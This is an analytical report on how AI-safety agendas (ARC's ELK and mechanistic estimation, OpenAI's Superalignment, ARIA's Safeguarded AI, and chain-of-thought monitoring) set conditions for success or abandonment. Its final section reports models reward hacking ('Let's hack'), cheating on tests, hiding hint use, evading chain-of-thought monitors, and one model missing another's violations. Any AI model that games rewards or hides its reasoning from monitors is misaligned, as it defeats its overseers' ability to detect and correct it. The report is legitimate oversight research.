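In early 2022, ARC offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for new strategies. One entrant, in *Consider trying the ELK contest I am*, liked the format because it asked people for a single "move and counter-move" instead of a solution to an overwhelming problem. In the first round, ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded eight of them a total of $70,000. By the end, it had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each.

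The prize did not lead to a solution to ELK, and ARC was still working on the problem when it published its next major paper later that year. The contest probably did more to interest people in the problem. For example, EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a research project that starts from ARC's problem and studies it in real models.

The contest also shows that the rule takes little work to apply. ARC could reject a proposal with a few paragraphs of argument, which the proposer could check. Redwood, by contrast, had to train its injury classifier and have contractors attack it before learning how far the method fell short.

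### Heuristic arguments

ARC's next idea was to ask why the camera shows a diamond. Normally it does so because the diamond is there. If researchers could explain the normal case in a form a computer could use, they might be able to flag any case where the same picture appeared for a different reason. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection.

ARC's proposed way to explain a network's behaviour is the heuristic argument, which estimates what the network will do from its structure. ARC now usually calls the result a mechanistic estimate. Unlike a proof, such an estimate can be wrong, and a better argument can replace it. Mathematicians often informally treat two things as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise, and ARC's 2022 paper *Formalizing the presumption of independence* starts from this principle.

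For example, about one number in 14 near one million is prime. If the primality of n + 2 were independent of the primality of n, both would be prime for about one n in 190. But n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even, and no even number above 2 is prime. Accounting for this doubles the estimate to about one in 95. Allowing for divisibility by 3 lowers it to about one in 127, and further corrections bring it to about one in 145, which is close to the true frequency.

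The same reasoning could help estimate the probability of rare catastrophes. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), a detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If researchers understand the network well enough to know that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the three probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three separately takes roughly three million samples, while finding a catastrophe by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸.

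A mechanistic estimate also must not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a simple argument about a network suggests that its average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. ARC's estimator would barely move from 0, because nothing it has found in the network's structure implies that the other inputs behave the same way. This is sensible for a network that may behave well only when someone is testing it, though it seems perverse for an honest one.

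### Competing with random sampling

According to *Competing with sampling*, ARC previously had "no particular benchmark" for deciding whether its estimates were good enough. In 2025 it chose random sampling, which means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well for the same amount of computation. It calls this the matching sampling principle. In simplified form, the requirement is:

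average of (estimate − true value)² ≤ V/N

Here V is the variance of the network's output, and N is the number of times one could run the network in the same computing time. If a network outputs 1 on half its inputs and 0 on the rest, V is 0.25. With time for 10,000 runs, the estimate's average squared error must be at most 0.000025, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.005.

The estimator may use an explanation about as long as the network's list of parameters. ARC found a counterexample to its first version of the principle, in which the explanation simply contained the answer. ARC therefore changed the principle to require the estimator to do well on randomly chosen questions about the network.

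In 2025, ARC reported success on several mathematical problems and said it believed it had an algorithm for random multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks whose layers each feed the next. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) gives the full result. The algorithm starts with the distribution of inputs and works out the means, variances and more complicated correlations of each layer in turn, without running the network on any input. For networks of width n and a fixed depth, it is in theory about n times faster than sampling at the same accuracy. On networks with four hidden layers of width 256, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations that sampling did.

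It did even better on rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing N samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30 percent. If N is a million, such an event happens once in 100 million runs, and sampling would almost certainly miss it.

This is a success against a strong baseline, but only on untrained networks. The algorithm also often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had not optimised it for the hardware. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the paper behind the result, lists very deep networks, narrow networks and trained networks as open problems. ARC has since launched a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks.

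Trained networks matter most, and they are harder because training can create exactly the correlations that the algorithm leaves out. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), the researcher Mike Winer, speaking for himself, describes a further obstacle. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals only what it does. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless. The worst-case method therefore led ARC, once again, to change a plan before building it. ARC now plans to watch the network during training and record each piece of structure as it appears.

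### AlgZoo

To study trained networks, ARC assembled a collection of very small ones, with 8 to 1,408 parameters each. The family it has studied longest is trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes three of these networks in detail.

The smallest network has ten parameters, handles lists of two numbers and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. ARC predicted this rate from the parameters with a handful of calculations, while sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. ARC's estimate for a network with 32 parameters and lists of three numbers roughly matched sampling.

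The third network has 432 parameters, handles ten numbers and is right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC worked out what five of its 16 hidden units do. One tracks the largest number before the most recent one, and another finds the largest number when one item is left out. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that was right 99 percent of the time. But they could not explain most of the other units or turn what they knew into a good estimate of the original network's accuracy.

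ARC also has a stricter measure called surprise accounting, which counts the coincidences that an explanation relies on or leaves unexplained. A yes-or-no check that could have gone either way adds one bit, and the explanation of the ten-parameter network totals about 40 bits. An explanation counts as full understanding only if its total is no more than the number of bits that training used to select the network. ARC thinks the 40-bit explanation plausibly qualifies.

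These tests differ in how clearly ARC has said what would count as success:

| Test | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates for wide random networks | Match sampling's error for the same computation | Passed, if the network is wide enough for its depth |
| Estimates for the 432-parameter network | Match sampling's error for the same computation, averaged over slightly altered copies | Not passed when ARC set the challenge |
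| Full understanding of a small network | No more bits of surprise than bits of optimisation | Plausibly passed at ten parameters, less clearly at 32 |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | None | Mostly on hold |

Even the clear pass marks leave some room for judgement, because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". The tests also don't fully address the problem ARC began with. Better estimates would show how often a detector reports a catastrophe, but a clever model might fool the detector, as the thief fools the camera. Anomaly detection was meant to help with this, but Winer writes that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he can't explain how it would work.

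### Methods that fail on paper but might work

The rule's main drawback is that it can rule out a useful method because of a situation that never arises. On its website, ARC accepts that the approach "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models". Debate may be such a method. According to Christiano, his former colleague Geoffrey Irving worried less about the problems with amplification and debate, partly because Irving wanted something good enough to work in practice. Christiano moved on to ELK, while Irving helped design a version of debate for arguments that can survive a few mistakes. Nobody has shown that this version works on real models, so it isn't clear that Christiano's standard led him to drop a working method.

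The rule also depends on what counts as plausible. Rohin Shah asked Christiano how convincing a story must be before he looks for a new algorithm. Christiano replied that he has "a pretty low bar" and treats a story as plausible until someone shows otherwise. But he did not always act on the first counterexample. He recalled discussing a hard case for amplification in about 2016, in which people who know only one language have to supervise a translation. He still thought until mid-2017 that amplification might work without many big changes, and concluded only by early 2018 that it needed something more fundamental. He explained that he had moved to applied work in 2016 and several problems seemed less clear at the time.

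A proposal with no known counterexample isn't proven safe. Christiano expected to have, at best, some convincing arguments and several years of failed attempts to find a counterexample, followed by a lot of practical testing.

### What would make ARC stop

Christiano's method can also end without a working algorithm. If every algorithm fails and he can't think of another, he tries to combine the failure stories into an explanation of why alignment might be impossible in the worst case. He calls this a second "victory condition", but he doesn't say how many failed proposals or years it would take for him to accept it.

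ARC says on its website that it expects to continue with similar theoretical problems until it becomes "more pessimistic about tractability" or grows enough to take on other work. Winer is more specific about one part of the agenda, which is finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of this, and he writes that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". In RAND's terms this is a signpost, although he doesn't say how long the failure would have to continue.

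Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), in which he announced that he was again leading the organisation, comes closest to giving a criterion for abandonment. He names two assumptions that ARC's work depends on. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding explanations for neural networks is not much harder than training the networks, which he thinks is less likely than not. He estimates that ARC has about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He describes ARC's work as a "specific and falsifiable technical bet" and says that if it fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

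This is unusually candid, but Christiano doesn't say which result would show that the bet had failed, or what ARC would do then. The first assumption is particularly hard to refute, because when nobody can find an explanation, someone can always argue that one exists but hasn't been found yet. The second is easier to test. ARC could, for example, promise to reconsider if no method matches sampling on the 432-parameter network within a year. Christiano himself expects the most ambitious version of the plan to fail nine times out of ten, so ARC may well have to act on such a promise.

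### The advance record

ARC's work on ELK gets the third grade because it had a general rule for dropping ideas. Christiano published the rule before the ELK report and the prize, and ARC applied it to individual proposals. Neither he nor ARC said when the rule would count against the whole agenda.

The 432-parameter challenge gets the highest grade, an explicit threshold, because ARC published a pass mark that outsiders can check, and did so before anyone had met it. The result on random networks has a weaker record because ARC already believed it had a working algorithm when it published the matching sampling principle. The current agenda as a whole gets the second-highest grade, a stated goal without a threshold. Christiano's figure of 6 to 12 months is a forecast of when ARC might learn that it has failed, and it comes with no commitment to stop.

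## Deadlines and funding stages: OpenAI's Superalignment team and ARIA's Safeguarded AI

ARC had been working for about five years before Christiano said when it might learn that its bet had failed. Two other programmes published a timetable at the start. OpenAI set its Superalignment team a problem to solve within four years, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) planned to release much of the money for its Safeguarded AI programme in stages. OpenAI closed its team after ten months, and ARIA cancelled the largest single award in its programme before choosing a recipient.

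### OpenAI's four-year deadline

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced OpenAI's Superalignment team in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023). The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, within four years. Existing alignment methods rely on people to judge what an AI does, and Leike and Sutskever did not expect people to be able to judge superintelligence reliably.

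OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use vast amounts of computing power to have it do much of the remaining work. The introduction to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) adds that this researcher must be trustworthy. The plan depends on this because an untrustworthy system could give its developers flawed methods for aligning its successors.

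To build a trustworthy automated alignment researcher, the Superalignment team planned to use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and to study how models generalise from tasks people can supervise to tasks they can't. It would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for problems in a model's internal workings. To test its methods, it would deliberately train some misaligned models and check whether the methods detected them.

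OpenAI also committed 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the work, to be used over the four years. That amount was fixed, so if the company's total computing power grew tenfold by 2027, the commitment would equal 2 percent of the new total. OpenAI did not state the amount in chips or hours, so outsiders could not check whether the team received it.

In a footnote to the announcement, OpenAI named two assumptions that might break down as AI advances: that models generalise well once deployed, and that they can't detect and undermine supervision during training. In another, it said that solving the problem includes convincing the machine-learning and safety communities that it has been solved. OpenAI set no intermediate targets, but it hoped that if the team fell short, its findings would at least help people plan.

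### Weak-to-strong generalization

The team's main result, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), concerned how a strong model generalises from a weaker supervisor. People will be the weaker supervisors of superhuman models, but nobody can test this yet, so the team used a small model in place of the people.

The researchers first trained the small model on correct answers to a task. It then labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and they trained a much larger model on those labels. A student that only copied its teacher would do no better than the teacher. But a large model may already know how to do the task, and could treat the labels as a hint about what the researchers want. To find out how well it could do, they also trained the large model on correct answers. They called their measure the performance gap recovered (PGR):

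PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct answers − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the large model reaches 90 percent when it trains on correct answers. A student that scores 75 percent has recovered half the gap.

GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when taught by a GPT-2-level model. The team then changed the training to reward the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's. This raised the figure to nearly 80 percent when teacher and student were furthest apart in ability.

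The results were much weaker for reward models, which predict which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. On this task, students typically recovered only about 10 percent of the gap, which would mean a score of 63 percent in the example above. Developers use reward models to train chatbots to behave as people want, so the method did worst on the task closest to how companies align models in practice. The team concluded that training on human feedback might scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

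The team also pointed out two ways in which the experiment might be easier than the real problem. First, a future model trained on huge amounts of human text may be very good at imitating human mistakes, and might learn to do that instead of giving its own best answer, like the reporter in ARC's vault example that tells people what they would believe. Second, GPT-4's training text included many examples of people performing similar tasks, which may have made its knowledge easier to bring out, but no such examples exist for abilities that no person has.

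Later theory makes the first worry more precise. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves upper and lower bounds on the student's errors in classification tasks, and traces the main limits to the teacher and the training objective. The teacher must be accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. The student must also not train so long that it learns the teacher's mistakes. For tasks with numerical answers, the paper proves under certain assumptions that:

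student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the student disagrees with the teacher by 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. This result depends heavily on the assumptions, since a student that disagreed at random would not improve. The method also needs a good teacher, which is awkward for alignment because people would rely on it most for questions they judge badly.

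### The end of the team

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities. He said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had come second to "shiny products". *Fortune* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised 20 percent of computing power. Sutskever did not make complaints like Leike's, and said he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI. OpenAI said it would integrate the team's work more deeply into its other research.

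None of them cited a research finding. The team had presented the poor result for reward models as a problem for further work, though it could have been a reason to rethink the plan. Leike soon joined Anthropic to work on the same subjects, including automated alignment research, so he evidently still believed in the agenda. The closure is evidence about how long a company will support such a team (AI companies have withdrawn other safety pledges too), but only weak evidence about whether the plan could have worked.

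The deadline played no visible part either. The four years end in July 2027, and OpenAI had not announced any earlier review at which it would have had to report what the team had achieved or how much computing power it had used.

Researchers were still pursuing automated alignment research in 2026. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports encouraging results, but only on failures that are relatively easy to score. The 2023 plan also requires automated researchers to do harder work, such as judging whether a new model is safe to deploy, and Bowkis and colleagues worry about this harder work.

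### The design of Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI was meant to let people use a powerful AI system without having to trust it. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding document of the £59 million programme, starts from the limits of testing. A test that uncovers dangerous behaviour is informative, but one that finds nothing gives little assurance about situations it did not cover. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted a limit p on the probability of an unsafe outcome that would hold for every starting condition C in an infinite family I:

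for every C in I: P(unsafe outcome, starting from C) ≤ p

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose first author is Dalrymple, describes the three parts needed to establish such a limit. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's surroundings behave. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier supplies an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

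One of Dalrymple's possible applications was balancing supply and demand on an electricity grid. The world model would cover things like demand, power stations and the weather, including what is uncertain about them. In simplified form, his example of a specification is:

P(someone comes to harm who would have been safe if the AI had done nothing) < 1/10,000

If a storm would have cut off a hospital anyway, this would not count against the AI. A powerful AI system would search for the proof, and a much simpler program would check it. People could then rely on the proof without trusting the system that found it, just as they can check a completed sudoku without knowing who solved it.

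In one version of the design, the verifier also works while the system is running. Before each action, it checks that a simple backup controller could still return the grid to a safe state afterwards. If it can't confirm this in time, the backup takes over.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. If the model leaves out a way for the grid to fail, the proof doesn't cover that failure. Dalrymple therefore wanted teams of people to audit the models, and software to detect data that did not fit them.

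He divided the programme into three areas, each meant to refute an objection. The first would build tools for writing models, specifications and proofs, to answer the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. The second, on machine learning, would answer the claim that AI with such proofs could not compete economically. The third would use the system in practice, to answer the claim that nobody would adopt it.

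Dalrymple's greatest hope was that governments and companies would agree to use the most advanced AI only inside such systems. In his simplified model of their incentives, this could happen if the approach made the world safe enough in under 15 years and meanwhile yielded more than 5 percent of the value of unconstrained AI. Few agendas give figures like these, but the figures describe when governments and companies would cooperate, and Dalrymple did not tie any decision about the programme to them.

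### The conditions on the money

ARIA published conditions for several stages of the programme:

| Stage | Money | Published condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and interfaces for the tools | £14.2m for 3–6 teams | Decision after 12 months on whether each team continues | Work on the tools continued |
| Machine learning, first phase | £1m for up to five teams | Write a full proposal for the second phase | ARIA funded "a handful" of teams |
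| Machine learning, second phase | £18m for one non-profit | ARIA may choose nobody; the winner needs £3.6m from elsewhere | Cancelled in 2025 |
| Applications, first phase | £5.4m for about ten teams | Show a suitable problem and a credible route to use | Projects allowed to finish |
| Applications, second phase | £8.2m or £8.4m (ARIA gave both figures) for 2–4 teams | Decision in early 2026, based on the first phase | Planned call dropped in 2026 |

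The condition on the tools was the most detailed. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call for software and interfaces (2025) said the agency would assess the software teams after a year on how well they had worked out what their users required, and the interface teams on whether they could identify, design and test a small set of interfaces. A team with no viable way forward would have to close its project. These criteria for abandoning a project have a date, although "viable" leaves room for judgement. They apply to individual teams, so every team could pass even if the programme's main assumptions were failing.

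ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call for a machine-learning organisation (2025) warned that ARIA might fund nobody if no applicant gave it enough confidence. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call for the second phase (2025) also asked applicants to propose a measure for each technical objective and to score existing AI tools on it. They then had to predict how the scores would change over two years, allowing for general progress in AI. These predictions could have been a good signpost for ARIA, because there would be little reason to fund the applicants' work if they expected ordinary models to improve almost as much without it.

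### Why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award

ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications were due to close on 1 October 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple recalled telling two colleagues that they would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

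The programme had assumed that it needed its own team to develop the machine-learning abilities it would use, but Dalrymple now expected many of them to appear soon in ordinary frontier models. Every such model in the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete, had also exceeded expectations. He stressed that he was responding to a trend across four or five models, not a single release.

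The published condition allowed ARIA to fund nobody if it lacked confidence in the applicants, but ARIA stopped because the work itself seemed less valuable. A good application would not necessarily have changed that. By stopping early, ARIA avoided a long selection process that it expected to end without an award, but it also decided before it could compare all the forecasts it had requested. Dalrymple knew something about the proposals, since ARIA had offered the first-phase teams at least two meetings with him.

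The evidence for the decision was reasonable but indirect. Success on long software tasks suggests that general AI models will get better at writing formal models and proofs. It doesn't show that they can do everything the cancelled team was meant to do, such as train a controller together with a proof of its safety, and ARIA's explanation includes no test of that.

The cancellation also left gaps elsewhere in the programme. Under ARIA's original schedule, the machine-learning organisation would approve the requirements for the tools in May 2026 and take over maintenance of the code in 2027. By May 2026, Nora Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple, who became a technical adviser, and her revised programme document, *Safeguarded AI*, listed the tools' long-term maintenance among the open questions.

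### Two more assumptions

Ammann's document confirms that ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. It adds that ARIA had also come to think it less likely that countries would agree in time to use advanced AI only behind verified safeguards, and had turned to making society more resilient to AI without such safeguards.

The applications work changed for a related reason. In a 2026 notice on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, ARIA said that fast progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI can serve both harmful and beneficial purposes. ARIA had planned to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than a general chatbot. Such a demonstration would reduce risk less if people could get equally dangerous systems without the safeguards.

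ARIA said outright that events had falsified one of its hypotheses, which funders seldom do. But it did not name the system or release responsible, and it had not specified in its 2024 plan what would count as falsification. ARIA also gave no results from the first-phase projects in its notice, although it had planned to base its decision on them. It let those projects finish and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress.

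ARIA moved the applications work to cybersecurity, reversing an earlier choice. Its *Safeguarded AI* call for applications (2024) had set verified software aside because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable, while ARIA's mission was to change what people thought possible. Ammann answers that earlier projects had verified small, critical components, but the effort of proving software correct had grown too quickly with its size. In Ammann's view, AI might now make it practical to verify large systems, and AI's growing ability to attack software made this more urgent.

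ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists £20 million for the new work, with three to six teams receiving roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. According to ARIA's current *Safeguarded AI* page, the teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner will attack each system they verify. ARIA may again make no awards in a given round. The attacks could give feedback much sooner than the original programme, which aimed to have a product in use by the end of 2027.

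The new plan, like Superalignment, assumes that AI systems can do much of the safety work. It relies on them less, because a small trusted program can check a proof regardless of who wrote it. People still have to judge whether the specification describes what they want, and Ammann expects this step to eventually need the most careful auditing. She also lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030", but names no sign by which ARIA could recognize that they were no longer steerable.

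### What a date leaves undecided

The planned award gave ARIA a reason to ask whether the machine-learning work was still worth £18 million. Without that decision ahead, it might have let the work continue without review. But the date did not establish how much progress in ordinary models would make the award unnecessary. ARIA could have said beforehand that it would cancel the award if existing models came within a stated distance of its technical targets. Applicants' baseline scores would then have helped it decide.

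OpenAI's deadline was too distant to have even this effect. An annual review could have required the company to publish how much computing power the team had received and how much progress it had made on reward models. Outsiders could then have seen whether the team lacked results or resources. This would have made the reasons for closing the team easier to judge, though it would not have forced OpenAI to keep it.

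### The advance record

Superalignment's goal gets the highest grade, "explicit threshold or date", because OpenAI set a four-year deadline and said roughly what success would mean. The decision to close the team gets the lowest grade, "nothing found in public", because OpenAI had published no conditions for closing it early.

Safeguarded AI's 12-month decision on the tools also gets the highest grade. The cancelled machine-learning award gets the second-highest, for a stated goal without a threshold. ARIA wanted AI with proofs of safety to outperform AI without them, but did not say how much general progress would make a dedicated team unnecessary. The dropped applications call gets the same grade because ARIA had set a date and a goal but had not said what result would end the work.

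## Readable chain of thought: an assumption measured before it fails

ARIA announced that events had falsified one of its hypotheses, but it had never specified what would count as falsification. Researchers who study the written reasoning of language models prepared for failure earlier. Many current models write out a chain of thought while working on a problem, before they answer or act, and another program can read this text and flag signs that the model intends to cheat or do harm. In July 2025, while such monitoring still worked fairly well, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere stated the assumption behind it, listed what could make it fail and asked developers to measure it. Fourteen months later, OpenAI released a model that was much harder to monitor.

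### Why written reasoning is informative

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, see an opportunity to catch bad intentions by reading a model's reasoning. Developers reward the final answer and mostly leave the reasoning alone, so a model can learn to keep a bad intention out of its answer while still writing it in its reasoning. Models that exploited flaws in their tasks have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

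Korbak and colleagues give two main reasons why a monitor may be able to catch such intentions. The first is that a model can't complete some tasks without writing down its reasoning. This is because of the design of the Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models. While a Transformer computes a token, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones, which limits how many steps it can carry out in a row. To continue a longer calculation, it has to write something down and read it back in at the first layer. The chain of thought therefore serves as working memory for hard tasks. People can usually understand it because models learn from human text to use words in their ordinary senses.

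The second reason is propensity, meaning that a model may think out loud even when it doesn't need to. Korbak and colleagues consider this a weaker basis for monitoring because a model could stop doing so. Their case for monitoring depends on the modest assumption that the text reveals enough for a monitor to catch misbehaviour it would otherwise miss. They don't claim that the text is complete, even on hard tasks, or that every dangerous action takes much reasoning.

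Necessity may also be a weaker basis for monitoring than it first seemed. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) scores monitoring separately on cases where the model needs its reasoning to reach the answer, and finds failures there too. A model may need to write out some reasoning and still not mention the factor that decided its answer.

### What could remove it

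Korbak and colleagues call monitorability fragile because it may depend on how developers train models today. If developers use much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, the model's reasoning could gradually drift from readable English. Developers could also make the reasoning harder to monitor by directly rewarding it for being short, tidy or inoffensive.

Some of the pressure on chain of thought is less obvious. The same weights often produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good may make the reasoning look good too. Developers who use a monitor to find and fix flaws in their training tasks may, over several training runs, end up selecting models whose reasoning the monitor doesn't flag. A new architecture might also let models do long calculations in their activations without having to write anything.

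Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create standard evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), and consider the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version, or might accept a small fall in return for much better alignment. Korbak and colleagues set no minimum score, and they listed as an open question how monitorable a chain of thought must be before developers can depend on it for safety.

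*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) adds an unusual signpost by linking its assumptions to prediction markets, where readers can bet on whether the assumptions will hold.

### How researchers score monitorability

Later in 2025, OpenAI introduced a framework with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which reuses six of them, describes three types of evaluation. In an intervention evaluation, researchers change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change influenced the answer. A process evaluation tests whether the reasoning contains the steps needed to solve a problem, such as the theorems behind a physics answer. An outcome-property evaluation tests whether the monitor can predict a property of the final response from the reasoning.

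The main score combines sensitivity, the share of real cases the monitor catches, with specificity, the share of innocent cases it correctly passes. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the formula:

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Some researchers report the square root, called the g-mean. Suppose a model writes 200 programs, 100 of which cheat on their tests, and a monitor reads only the reasoning:

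| | Cheating programs flagged | Honest programs passed | g-mean² | g-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 80 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Second model, which mentions cheating less often | 40 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Monitor that flags everything | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Monitor that flags at random | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Multiplying the two rates prevents a monitor from scoring well by flagging everything. But the score depends on the monitor as well as the model, and it doesn't show whether monitoring is good enough in practice. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the first monitor in the table would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. Korbak and colleagues note that this can be acceptable if the system can easily generate a different action. Redwood's story filter did this when it discarded a sentence.

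OpenAI found that monitoring the reasoning was far more effective than monitoring outputs alone. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, according to a summary by Winsome Marketing, a marketing agency. OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its training runs and saw no material decline on average, though it fell on some tasks that needed little reasoning.

Results also depend on what counts as revealing a hint's influence. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment from April 2025 in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25 percent of the cases where it had used one. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being explicitly mentioned. For some models, more than half of the explanations judged unfaithful for not mentioning the hint were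 faithful by other measures.

The full evaluations are expensive to run often. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore proposes asking an ordinary language model to rate the chain of thought for legibility (roughly, whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (roughly, whether it contains the reasoning behind the answer). These ratings are easier to obtain than full evaluation results but less directly relevant, since reasoning that looks clear and complete can still leave out a bad intention.

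In March 2026, OpenAI began reporting another indirect measure, controllability, or how often a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning. In one test, the model must answer a genetics question without writing the word "chromosome". A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request would presumably struggle to disguise it. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives GPT-5.4 Thinking's score as 0.3 percent when its reasoning is 10,000 characters long. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time.

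### The decline in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reported that monitorability had fallen since the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors in adversarial tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about 28 pages on the subject, including an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI thus published its results much as the position paper had recommended.

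Controllability had also risen sharply. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Financial Express's *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9 percent for Astra. The March figure isn't directly comparable because it is for longer reasoning, which is harder to control. A high score shows what a model can do on request, not what it does unprompted. Across 12 models, *The First Few Tokens Matter* found that the relationship between controllability and monitorability varied with the kind of instruction and the evaluation.

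OpenAI pointed out that its worrying findings came largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but if the flagging system relied on the models' reasoning, Astra could have received fewer flags partly because it is harder to monitor.

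In November, an OpenAI team that included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, studied what makes chains of thought easier or harder to monitor. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses two proxies for monitorability, controllability and how well a model reasons without a chain of thought. Models that had become better at predicting text reasoned better without a chain of thought, and some architecture changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. The team expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

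The November result reverses part of the reassurance from March. The March study had found that one form of reinforcement learning reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten. This suggested that further training would keep controllability low, but the trend guaranteed little about later models.

Korbak and colleagues had also listed architecture among the threats. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts were concerned about Astra's use of looped Transformers, which run activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing a token. The experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent for companies that might take the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead an industry standard on monitorability. Both had signed the 2025 position paper.

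GPT-6.2 Astra was released in November, and its system card, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports a further decline in some tests. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, expects this kind of monitoring to soon have little value in the cases that matter.

A result from the AI Security Institute challenges the assumption more directly. According to Exame, the institute had GPT-6.2 Astra review simulated records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. The reviewer missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 percent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain why the miss rate rose. Closely related models may share blind spots, so a different monitor might have done better.

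### Protecting the assumption and preparing for its failure

In RAND's terms, the monitorability score is a signpost, since it gives evidence about the assumption regardless of a company's progress on its models. Keeping automated graders from seeing the reasoning is a shaping action, because a model penalised for writing that it intends to cheat may learn to stop writing it and cheat anyway. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI included this precaution in the guidelines it published in September.

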